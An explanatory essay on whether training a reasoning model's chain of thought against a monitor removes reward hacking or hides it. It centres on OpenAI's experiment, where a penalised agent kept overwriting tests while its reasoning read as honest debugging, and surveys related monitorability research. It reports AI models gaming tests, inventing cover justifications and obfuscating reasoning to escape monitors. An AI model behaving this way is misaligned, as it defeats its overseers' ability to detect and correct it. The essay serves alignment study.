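# Does training a model's reasoning to meet set criteria remove misbehaviour or hide it?

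## What does it mean to train a model's reasoning, and what counts as hiding intent?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers a question or takes an action. This working is called its chain of thought (CoT). Most of it is in ordinary language, so people and other programs can read it. Developers do so partly to look for misbehaviour, since a model that cheats at a programming task has often written about doing so beforehand. They can also train on what they find, by penalising the model whenever its CoT contains a plan to cheat. OpenAI reported an experiment of this kind in March 2025, in which some of the cheating continued after the incriminating text had disappeared. Whether such training removes misbehaviour or hides it depends partly on what "hides" means.

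### How reward shapes a chain of thought

Users of chatbots that predate reasoning models could get a chain of thought (CoT) by asking for an answer "step by step", but it was ordinary output, trained like any other reply to look helpful and harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reasoning models, which use the CoT as working memory. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a stack of layers to produce each word or part of a word. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the CoT, and on hard tasks some of the working must appear there. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. On easy tasks the model could do without the CoT, and any working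 it writes down reflects a habit, which they call the propensity to think out loud.

Models acquire this way of working through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 complete attempts, CoT and answer together, and each attempt gets a reward. The training program then works out an "advantage" for each:

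advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable, while other terms in the formula limit how far one update can move the model. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Repeating this for about ten thousand steps raised the score of DeepSeek's first such model on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The update applies to the whole attempt, so the CoT before a rewarded answer becomes more probable along with the answer, even if nobody graded the CoT.

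The arithmetic also doesn't depend on how an attempt earned its reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task, and points out that training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model must solve a programming problem and earns 3.0 points if its code passes the tests, which run through a function named run_tests(). The model's code can redefine that function to bypass the tests and still earn the points. The reward is misspecified, meaning that it favours something other than completing the intended task. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem fail without cheating and the last one overwrites the function, and the rewards are 0 for a failure and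 1 for the hack, then the hack has an advantage of +3.87 and is the only attempt in the group that training makes more likely.

Developers have not eliminated this kind of behaviour. Gui gave current coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment from which the answers had been carefully removed, and nearly every model still searched for them.

### Where the grader can look

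A grader can read the final output, the CoT, or both. The output reward is the part of the reward that depends only on the final answer or action, and the CoT reward is the part that depends only on the text of the CoT. If a grader reads both together, its score may not divide neatly into these parts, but it can still penalise the model for something written in the CoT.

The training of DeepSeek's model included all of these. In mathematics and coding, the accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right or the program passed its tests. To stop the model from mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the CoT that were in the target language. This slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the CoT more readable. For harmlessness, a separate grading model scored the entire response, including the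 reasoning. DeepSeek based the helpfulness score on only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

CoT pressure is training that rewards or penalises a model for what its CoT says. The language reward and the harmlessness grade are both examples. The language reward depends on the share of English words in a passage, which has little to do with whether the passage describes cheating. A harmlessness grader, however, can penalise the very sentence an overseer would want to read. Other criteria that Korbak and colleagues list include brevity, valid steps, a certain style and the absence of offensive content.

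Criteria of this kind work through the reward, and they need not appear in any text given to the model. In contrast, a user who writes "reason in French" in a prompt is giving the model an explicit instruction, which it may or may not follow and which does not change its parameters.

### Four results of training against a monitor

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads another model's reasoning, actions or internal activations and flags misbehaviour. Developers can use it only to raise alerts, which leaves the monitored model unchanged, or they can include its outputs in the reward, which is called training against the monitor. Models trained this way can differ in whether they still misbehave and whether their chain of thought reveals it.

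| | The CoT shows a plan to misbehave | The CoT shows no such plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaviour persists** | Open hacking. Training has not worked, but a monitor can still catch the hack. | Hidden hacking. The model still overwrites the tests and the CoT reads like honest work. |
| **Misbehaviour absent** | Removal, with some talk left over. The CoT mentions the hack and the model then solves the problem properly. | Removal, with nothing in the text to flag. |

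Only the bottom row counts as removal. When training produces the top right cell, researchers call it obfuscated reward hacking, meaning the hacking continues but the CoT no longer reveals it. A monitor reading the CoT gives the same clean verdict for both cells in the right-hand column. Zhou and Tao (2026) therefore argue in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a low monitor score does not show that the behaviour is gone, and that someone has to check the behaviour separately.

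The bottom left cell, which is easy to overlook, covers cases such as a model writing in its CoT that the code could redefine run_tests() but that this would defeat the purpose, then going on to a real solution. A penalty on any mention of the hack would penalise this honest attempt but not a hack that the CoT never mentions.

Each cell describes a single attempt, but a trained model makes many. Suppose that hacking falls from 60% of attempts to 20%, and that the CoT shows no sign of the hacking that remains. Training has then removed two-thirds of the hacking and hidden the rest, so neither "removed" nor "hidden" alone describes the whole run. "Absent" also means only that nobody found misbehaviour where they looked. A model that has stopped overwriting one test function may still exploit some other flaw.

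### Intent, concealment and omission

The word "intent" can suggest more about a model than anyone has measured, so here it means only a plan that the text states or that an observer can infer from the model's behaviour. It implies nothing about inner experience. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the word in much the same way when it describes checking for "evidence of intent to reward hack in the model's thinking or actions".

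Intent is easy to identify when a model states its plan. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning traces that contain phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Inferring intent from conduct takes more judgement, and Gui's rules for doing so don't require the model to state its intent. If a coding agent lists a project's whole history with a routine command and happens to find the future fix, Gui counts that as honest work, because engineers use the command every day and the agent wasn't looking for the fix. Gui counts it as reward hacking when an agent digs through the version-control system's raw storage for deleted commits containing the fix, since ordinary engineering hardly ever requires that.

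When misbehaviour persists but the CoT does not show it, there are at least three possible explanations. The CoT may conceal the misbehaviour with a false reason or a cover story. It may only omit something that influenced the output. Or the misbehaviour may have been so simple that it needed no written reasoning, so there was no written plan to hide.

Omission is common. In April 2025 Anthropic published tests in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where the hint had affected the answer, and checked whether the CoT mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. With the more worrying hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The CoTs that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than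 those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment that comes closer to concealment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, and the model learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions. In most of the test settings, its CoT acknowledged the hack less than 2% of the time, and it often invented a justification instead. For example, when asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer and given a hint that wrongly pointed to fish, the model argued at length that fish was correct. Such text can be described as concealment because it misleads the reader, but it doesn't show that the model planned to mislead anyone. The CoT may only have supplied arguments for an answer the model had already taken from the hint.

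The best example of misbehaviour that needs no reasoning comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues that sets out a large suite of tests for monitors. In the Flaky-tools environment, the tasks are impossible because something essential is missing. For instance, a question about a chart arrives without the chart, or every tool the model calls fails. The model misbehaves if it claims to have done the task or doesn't admit that the task could not be done. In some cases, the CoT contained nothing that would help the monitor detect this, and Guan and colleagues suggest that this kind of lie probably requires no reasoning. Overwriting a test function without getting caught takes more steps, which are more likely to show up in the CoT.

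A CoT that doesn't mention a plan is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that training taught a model to hide anything. Showing this also requires evidence that the model's CoT used to state the plan and stopped doing so during training, while the behaviour continued. Since models leave out a good deal by default, the comparison has to be with that default, not with a model that writes everything down.

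### Monitorability and faithfulness

Anthropic's hint tests measure faithfulness, which is how far the CoT reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it is shown. People often treat the two as the same because a CoT that left out everything important would score badly on both.

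A chain of thought (CoT) can easily have either faithfulness or monitorability without the other. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips writing "2×2=4" in the middle of a long multiplication. The CoT is not fully faithful, because it omits a step the model computed, but a monitor that knows 2×2=4 can still follow it easily. A faithful CoT in French, however, is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Monitoring can therefore fail because the information is missing or because the monitor can't interpret it, so its success depends on the monitor as much as on the model. OpenAI's team prefers to measure monitorability because it considers full faithfulness more than oversight needs and hard or impossible to measure.

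Experiments support the distinction. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to reason more briefly and measured both properties. They tested faithfulness by checking whether the CoT on one question helped another model predict the answers to related questions. They tested monitorability by checking whether a monitor reading only the CoT could tell that a biasing remark had changed the answer. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models' answers had become less consistent, which no explanation could have fixed. Monitorability largely held up, except under very heavy compression. This makes sense, because a single sentence can be enough to acknowledge that a user's opinion swayed the answer.

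A monitor can also fail when it has enough information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the CoT, the final answer and even the reference answer. On one model's analyses, their exact accuracy was 0.42, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 0.53. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. That seems right. Whether CoT pressure has hidden a hack is therefore first a question about monitorability, and a question about faithfulness only where the monitor fails because information is missing.

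### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with a score they call g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest attempts that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0 because the true negative rate is 0.

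G-mean² is preferable to more familiar scores because training changes how often a model hacks. In 1,000 attempts that include 500 hacks, the monitor just described catches 400 hacks and raises 50 false alarms. Its F1, a standard measure that combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, is 0.84. If training cuts the hacks to 50, the monitor catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms. Its F1 drops to 0.43, although it is just as good at telling a hack from honest work. Its g-mean² is 0.72 both times. But quite different monitors can have the same g-mean². One that catches 72% of hacks with no false alarms also scores 0.72, so anyone worried about missed hacks will want to see both the share of hacks caught and the false alarm rate.

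Computing such a score requires knowing independently what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test, which determine this in different ways.

An intervention test changes something in the model's input and checks whether a monitor can detect the influence. The simplest version adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D. But some models would have picked D anyway. If 25% of answers are D without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers in the hinted group, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of those D answers, and partial marks if it flags fewer. They also measure false alarms separately with and without the hint, so that a monitor cannot do well by being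 right about only one group.

A process test uses problems that have few known solution methods. One gives the distance a muon (a short-lived particle) travels in a laboratory before it decays, together with its average lifetime, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three methods, all from special relativity. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor is tested on whether it can find that method in the CoT. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of them, since it may have chosen a sound method and made an arithmetic mistake. This leaves no clear negatives, so Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1, which makes the score equal to the true positive rate.

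An outcome-property test uses behaviour that one can label from the result alone. The impossible coding tasks, for example, set requirements that no program can meet, such as running faster than is achievable or fitting into too few characters. If the tests pass, the model must have subverted them. The monitor has to find evidence of this from the CoT alone, from the actions and final answer alone, or from everything. Comparing its performance across these conditions shows how much the CoT adds. Across the whole suite, a monitor that saw only the CoT did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers.

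This last kind of test is the most relevant to reward hacking, but it works only if the model still hacks. In the version of the suite released in 2026, Guan and colleagues do not report a score for such a test if it yields fewer than three positive cases. A model that has stopped hacking has no true positive rate for hacks, so g-mean² can show that hacking has become harder to detect, but only a count of the hacks can show that it has stopped.

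## What happened when OpenAI penalised a model for thinking about cheating?

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and five colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating while a model was being trained. The monitor was very good at this when its alarms didn't affect the model's reward. When they lowered the reward whenever the model set off an alarm, it cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed nearly all the remaining cheating.

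### Watching for hacks

OpenAI monitored a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, its reasoning models of the time. In each task, the model was given a partly written software project and had to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of the code works. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it alternated between writing its CoT and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file.

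Baker's team used GPT-4o, an older, non-reasoning OpenAI model, as the monitor and gave it only a simple prompt. The monitor read the agent's CoT, actions and final output. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes two of the hacks. In one, the agent ended programs early and reported success. In the other, it created files with the required names but left them empty.

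Twice during the run, the agent found a hack that worked in nearly all of the training environments, and the hacking rate rose sharply. Each time, OpenAI staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed it, which brought the rate down sharply without any penalty on the CoT.

OpenAI also ran a monitor that saw only the agent's actions, such as its edits and the commands it typed. The fuller monitor caught almost all the hacks that this one caught, plus many that it missed. OpenAI calls the fuller one the "CoT monitor", which is slightly misleading because it saw the actions too.

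The size of the gap is a little odd, because both of the widespread hacks are visible in the code. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, identifies them as exiting the program early and marking tests as skipped, and wonders why the action monitor did not do better. GPT-4o's limited ability to read code may explain part of the gap. But better monitors still seem to benefit from the CoT. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that extra reasoning time helped monitors of another model, o4-mini, more when they could read its CoT than when they saw only its actions and answers.

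OpenAI expects the gap to widen as agents do more complex work. A bug that an agent has planted in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find from the code alone, and much easier to find if the agent has written down that it is planting one.

### Penalising the alarms

Since the monitor could find hacks, Baker's team tested whether they could also use it to train an agent not to hack. They trained a baseline agent as before and another under CoT pressure, giving it a lower reward whenever the monitor flagged its CoT. In this experiment, the monitor read only the CoT.

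To measure how much cheating the monitor missed, the researchers needed another way to identify it. Mowshowitz describes the setting as a toy task open to a simple hack that would be very easy to detect. OpenAI could therefore sort the attempts by what the agent did as well as by what the monitor flagged.

OpenAI plots three results for each agent over the course of training, each as a fraction of all attempts:

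- **Honest solutions.** The pressured agent completed more tasks without cheating than the baseline agent.
- **Cheating that the monitor caught.** The baseline agent's cheating shows up here. Very little of the pressured agent's does.
- **Cheating that the monitor missed.** Almost all of the pressured agent's cheating is here.

Both agents started to cheat during training, at the points marked on each plot. Total cheating, the sum of the two cheating curves, was lower for the pressured agent than for the baseline.

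OpenAI's text gives no percentages for these curves, but invented numbers can show how the results fit together. Suppose each agent makes 100 attempts late in training:

| Result | Baseline agent | Pressured agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 30 | 40 |
| Cheating, caught | 45 | 2 |
| Cheating, missed | 5 | 38 |
| Failure without cheating | 20 | 20 |

Here the penalty has cut cheating by 20%, from 50 attempts to 40, but it has cut alarms by 96%, from 45 to 2. Someone who saw only the alarms would conclude that the penalty had almost eliminated cheating. Undetected cheating has also risen from 5 attempts to 38, so the overseer is in one respect worse off than before the penalty.

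Comparing the penalised agent with the baseline gives good evidence that training changed what the CoT revealed. The baseline agent's CoT revealed its cheating. The penalised agent cheated somewhat less often, but its CoT mostly didn't reveal the cheating that remained.

### What the two agents wrote

OpenAI published one example from each agent. In the baseline example, the agent's plan is clear without seeing the code. It writes that it can define a function that always skips all the tests, and that adding this function to a configuration file should work. It then adds the function.

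In the pressured agent's example, a test expects a counter to be zero after a certain operation. In its CoT, the agent goes through possible causes and traces the error to a function that raises the counter when it apparently shouldn't. This reads like ordinary debugging. The last line proposes fixing the function, "or test adapted to behavior". The agent then replaces the test's check on the counter with a command that does nothing, and leaves a code comment saying that the counter might be 0 or 1 and that it is adjusting the expectation.

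OpenAI comments that a reader of the CoT in this example could not clearly tell that the agent would hack the tests. That is fair, but part of the plan is still visible. "Test adapted to behavior" describes what the agent went on to do, although it could also describe an honest correction to a faulty test. A reader who also saw the edit could easily connect the phrase to it.

The rest of the reasoning may have been a cover story, or the agent may have really tried to find the bug before switching to something easier. Deleting a check takes so little planning that the agent may not have needed to write any down. The two examples also come from different tasks and involve different hacks, so they can't show how the penalty would have changed the CoT on the same problem. The evidence for the pattern comes from the curves, and the examples only illustrate it.

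### "The majority" or "not all"?

OpenAI summarises the result differently in its post's subtitle and body. In the subtitle, it writes that penalising models' bad thoughts "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior" and "makes them hide their intent". In the body, it writes that optimising the chain of thought "does not eliminate all misbehavior" and "can cause a model to hide its intent".

The body's claim about misbehaviour is true if the pressured agent cheats at all, but the subtitle's stronger claim is true only if that agent cheats more than half as often as the baseline agent. The curves support both claims in this experiment, because the pressured agent still cheated and total cheating fell only slightly. But the subtitle could easily leave a reader thinking that the penalty did nothing useful, when the agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly.

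The change from "makes" to "can" matters more. "Makes" reasonably describes what happened to this agent, but it is too strong as a general claim about reasoning models. An experiment on one kind of task can show that a penalty may have this effect, but not that it always will. The body's wording is therefore better for other cases. Researchers who cite the work have kept the "can". Zhou and Tao write that putting a CoT monitor in the reward "can induce obfuscated hacking", and Wong and colleagues write that such penalties "can fail to suppress the behavior".

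Press reports described the result less carefully. The full headline in Live Science says that punishing AI "just makes it hide better", and the article adds that the punishment did not make the model fix its behaviour, though it later acknowledges that the penalty "did somewhat improve its results". The article also opens by describing punishment for "deceptive or harmful actions". This is wrong, because OpenAI penalised the agent for what its CoT contained. An agent that deleted a test after an innocent-looking CoT received no penalty.

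OpenAI wrote of optimising the CoT "to adhere to specific criteria", such as not thinking about reward hacking. A trade-press account, Harshit's *Pressuring AI Models to Avoid Cheating Could Backfire* (2025), summarises this as pressure for "strict adherence" without saying what the models are supposed to adhere to. A reader could easily take this to mean that telling a model to follow its instructions strictly makes it deceptive. OpenAI did not test that, since it applied its criterion only through the penalty.

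### The monitor could not see the code

The most important limit on the result is that the agent could hack in this way only because the monitor that triggered the penalty saw the agent's CoT and not its actions. OpenAI states this in the caption to the two examples. It chose this design to study the effect of supervising the CoT in isolation.

Showing the monitor only the CoT made it easier for the researchers to tell what penalising the CoT did. The agent could avoid the penalty just by changing that text, while the tests still rewarded a successful hack. If the monitor had also seen the code, the agent could have avoided alarms by changing its CoT, disguising its code, or both.

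OpenAI calls the remaining cheating "undetectable by the monitor", but that monitor could not look at the agent's edits. A monitor that could would have seen the agent delete the check on the counter. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent could have fooled a monitor with access to everything, or that penalties from such a monitor would have had the same result. Under such penalties, the agent might have learned to solve the tasks properly or to write hacks that look innocent in the code, and nothing in this experiment favours either outcome.

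OpenAI may have made the result almost inevitable by giving the agent such an easy way to avoid the penalty. This somewhat weakens the case for the subtitle, but it does much less to weaken the claim that CoT pressure *can* have this effect, since one clear case is enough to establish that. The setup is also less artificial than it may seem. A monitor that can see all 10,000 lines of a difficult piece of code may still not understand what the code does. It would then depend on the CoT almost as much as OpenAI's monitor did.

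That comparison has limits, though. Unlike deleting a check, planting a subtle flaw across a large program might take a long chain of dependent steps, which Korbak and colleagues argue has to pass through the CoT. It could be much harder to remove the signs of such a plan without also removing the model's ability to carry it out. The experiment shows what happened with an easy hack, but overseers most need the CoT for hard ones.

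Outside researchers also can't simply rerun the experiment with a different monitor, because, as Wong and colleagues point out, OpenAI's environments are closed source.

### Leaving the chain of thought alone

OpenAI concludes from these results that developers should not apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models, at least until they understand its effects better. OpenAI argues that the penalty brought a "small improvement to capabilities" but left the researchers without a monitor that had been working well.

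The recommendation creates a problem for companies that want to show users the reasoning. An unrestricted CoT may break a company's content policies, and training the model not to write the offending material would again apply CoT pressure. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the CoT before users see it, which leaves the original available to monitors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, welcomed the post. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kokotajlo recalls that people had speculated since at least 2023 that training bad thoughts out of the CoT would produce "obfuscated bad thoughts". He was pleased that OpenAI had now done the experiment, and even more pleased that it had attached a strong recommendation. He thinks an untrained CoT is mainly valuable for science. While researchers can still mostly tell what models are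 thinking, they can study how a training environment and a developer's written rules for a model affect its reasoning.

Kokotajlo doubted that the recommendation would survive commercial pressure. With much more reinforcement learning, CoTs might turn into a compressed language that people can't read, or developers might find that models perform better when they reason without words. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors or agree among themselves to keep it. Kokotajlo expected most to give it up. Mowshowitz was less sure that the technology would develop that way, and thought that a company would often find it worth paying for more computation to get a model it could trust.

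Others disagreed about how far the result extends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thought the most important finding was that training against a static monitor, one that stays the same throughout, will probably produce a model that hides its hacks. Mowshowitz expects much the same from a monitor that changes during training. OpenAI's post doesn't settle this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it is probably better not to optimise against the CoT, but warned that this is not a cure-all, since a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the CoT anyway.

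The recommendation is not an absolute ban. OpenAI reports that light optimisation pressure can produce models that are both more capable and better aligned, which fits the increase in honest solutions. Mowshowitz thinks that with a little pressure the agent first learns to avoid the penalty by not hacking, and with a lot more it learns to avoid it by fooling the monitor. If that is right, a developer would want to stop after the agent learns not to hack but before it learns to fool the monitor.

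The number of alarms falls in both phases, so a developer can't tell from the alarms when the first phase has given way to the second. Baker's team could see the change because they had another way of counting the hacks. OpenAI accepts that the point at which a model begins to hide its intent will be hard to measure in practice, and advises anyone who uses even light supervision to proceed with "extreme caution".

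## Why would training teach a model to hide its intent?

The agent that OpenAI penalised for incriminating reasoning mostly kept cheating but stopped writing about it. It earned reward for passing the tests and lost reward for setting off the monitor, so an attempt that hacked the tests without mentioning the hack earned the reward and avoided the penalty. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common, so it could produce this behaviour without the agent deliberately deceiving anyone.

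### Adding up the reward

Korbak and colleagues explain that a CoT can reveal a plan to cheat when the reward depends only on the final answer. Training then affects the CoT much as it affects the numbers inside the network, so the CoT can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the output.

CoT pressure removes this protection. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, write the new reward as a simple subtraction:

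reward = output reward − CoT penalty

For example, suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if a monitor that reads its CoT flags it. A strategy's average reward is then its chance of passing minus its chance of being flagged.

| Strategy | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 35% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Open hack | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
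| Concealed hack | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |

The concealed hack passes slightly less often because a model that doesn't write out its plan will sometimes botch it. Without the penalty, the open hack would be the best strategy, at 1.00 against the concealed hack's 0.95, but the penalty makes it the worst.

The effect of training then depends on what the model tries. If 70% of its attempts are open hacks and the rest are honest, the average reward is 0.14. Honest attempts score above that and open hacks below it, so training makes honest work more common, as the penalty's designers hoped. But if even a few attempts are concealed hacks, they score far above all the others.

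A toy calculation shows how each strategy's share of attempts changes. It starts with one concealed hack in every 1,000 attempts. Each round multiplies every strategy's share by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that strategy's average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Honest | Open hack | Concealed hack | All hacking | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
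| 0 | 29.9% | 70.0% | 0.1% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 33.2% | 3.3% | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 6.0% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 7.8% |
| 15 | 7.2% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 4.8% |

Hacking falls by almost half and then rises above its starting level, while the alarms fall throughout. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed at the same pattern in OpenAI's agent, which he thought would first learn not to hack and later learn to fool the monitor. Without the penalty, this rule would take hacking to almost 100%, nearly all of it open. The penalised model therefore ends up hacking slightly less than an unpenalised one and much less visibly, as in OpenAI's experiment. Because the numbers are invented, they don't show how long each phase would last in a real training run.

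### Training can only reinforce what the model tries

If the concealed hack started at exactly 0%, multiplying would never raise its share, and honest work would reach 97% by round 15. So the result depends heavily on whether the model ever produces a concealed hack, and how often.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how rare a useful action can be before reinforcement learning misses it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training puzzles showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only success.

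When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and training removed a quarter to a half of the small probability that the models had given the hammer. Most runs learned the switch for either all nine tested puzzle rules or none.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that used the hammer and won. The chance of learning it was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

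These models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and had no chain of thought to hide anything in. The threshold of 35 is specific to the puzzles and the training recipe. But if concealment spreads in a similar way, two runs with the same penalty could end very differently, and the absence of hiding in a short run would be weak evidence that a longer run would also be free of it.

Concealment may also be much more common at the start of training than one attempt in 1,000. In Anthropic's hint tests, models usually left out the hints that had affected their answers, even though mentioning them carried no penalty. A model that already leaves out so much doesn't have to invent a cover story. The penalty spares the attempts in which it hacks without mentioning it, so training makes such attempts more common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical work on reinforcement learning,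 reports results consistent with this kind of selection. In its runs, training mostly sharpened abilities that the model already had. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

### Changing one number at a time

In the invented example, training favours concealed hacking because hacking is much easier than honest work and the monitor rarely catches a concealed hack. If the model got better at the task, so that honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, honest work would get an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a concealed hack, under the same monitor and penalty.

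If honest success is back at 35% and the monitor reads the code as well as the CoT, honest work can again earn more than hacking. For example, if the monitor flags 70% of concealed hacks, their expected reward falls to 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Wong and colleagues did a similar calculation for their own coding environment. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, they estimated an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

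A developer might prefer to keep the weaker monitor and raise the penalty. With a penalty of P, a concealed hack earns 0.95 − 0.05P, which drops below 0.35 once P is more than 12. That works only because the example has no false alarms. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest attempts, both strategies lose 0.05P, and the concealed hack stays 0.60 ahead however large P is. In general, honest work pays better only if

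P × (flag rate for concealed hacks − flag rate for honest attempts) > 0.60

where 0.60 is how much more often the concealed hack passes the tests. A heavier penalty can make up for a monitor that catches few concealed hacks, but not for one that can't tell them from honest work.

The averages also hide differences between problems. A success rate of 35% could come from a mix of problems the model nearly always solves and problems it almost never solves. Honest work might score higher on the easy problems, but on those where it succeeds only 5% of the time, the concealed hack would score 0.85 higher.

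### When the two rewards conflict

In 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting, before training, which rewards will make a model's chain of thought (CoT) harder to monitor. They separate the text of the CoT from the computation that produces the answer. The CoT reward acts on the text, while the output reward acts on the computation, because the model has to do the work that leads to a high-scoring result.

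The CoT reward and the output reward are "in conflict" when text that earns a high CoT reward can't describe the computation needed for a high output reward. For example, if a monitor penalises any talk of cheating and the model has to cheat to pass the tests, accurately describing what it is doing will always lower its reward.

Rewards are "orthogonal" when some text can both score well and accurately describe the model's computation. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a reward for writing only in capital letters. A model can write in capitals that it is about to hack the unit tests and still get the full reward. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language looks orthogonal for the same reason.

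Rewards are "aligned" when writing high-scoring text leads the model to do computation that also improves its answers. A grader that rewards sound steps in a derivation might have this effect. The framework predicts that monitorability will fall when rewards conflict, stay about the same when they are orthogonal and improve when they are aligned.

The team tested these predictions in two environments. One was a coding task that involved planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, the model tracked a coin through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The team used both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that puts the feedback in the model's prompt instead of updating its parameters. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others.

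Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimise. The researchers think this is because models have a strong default towards transparent reasoning, and overcoming it takes a lot of training pressure. They think this helps explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't obfuscate their reasoning, despite having an incentive to.

Two environments are limited evidence for a general rule, and tracking a coin is very different from the work companies give coding agents. But the framework makes falsifiable predictions, and it doesn't imply that all CoT pressure is equally dangerous.

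Its three categories can't show degrees of conflict. They describe a reward on a particular task, and the same reward can change category on another. In the coin task, a length penalty counted as conflicting because the model had to abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. The same penalty would be harmless on a task whose working fits easily within the limit. With a penalty on talk of cheating, the conflict also depends on how good the model is. When honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the model can earn a high output reward with computation that it can describe freely, and most of the conflict disappears.

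### Does the reasoning start out transparent?

A reward for capital letters is the same whether or not the model's CoT mentions its hack, so it gives the model no incentive to hide or reveal anything. If the CoT stays informative, that is because the model already tended to write down its plans. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that models start with this tendency, but they don't assume that the CoT always reflects the model's internal computation.

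Their assumption is reasonable for many models on difficult problems. It is weaker when a model can answer without much reasoning, as Anthropic's hint tests show, and it may be getting weaker in general. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models.

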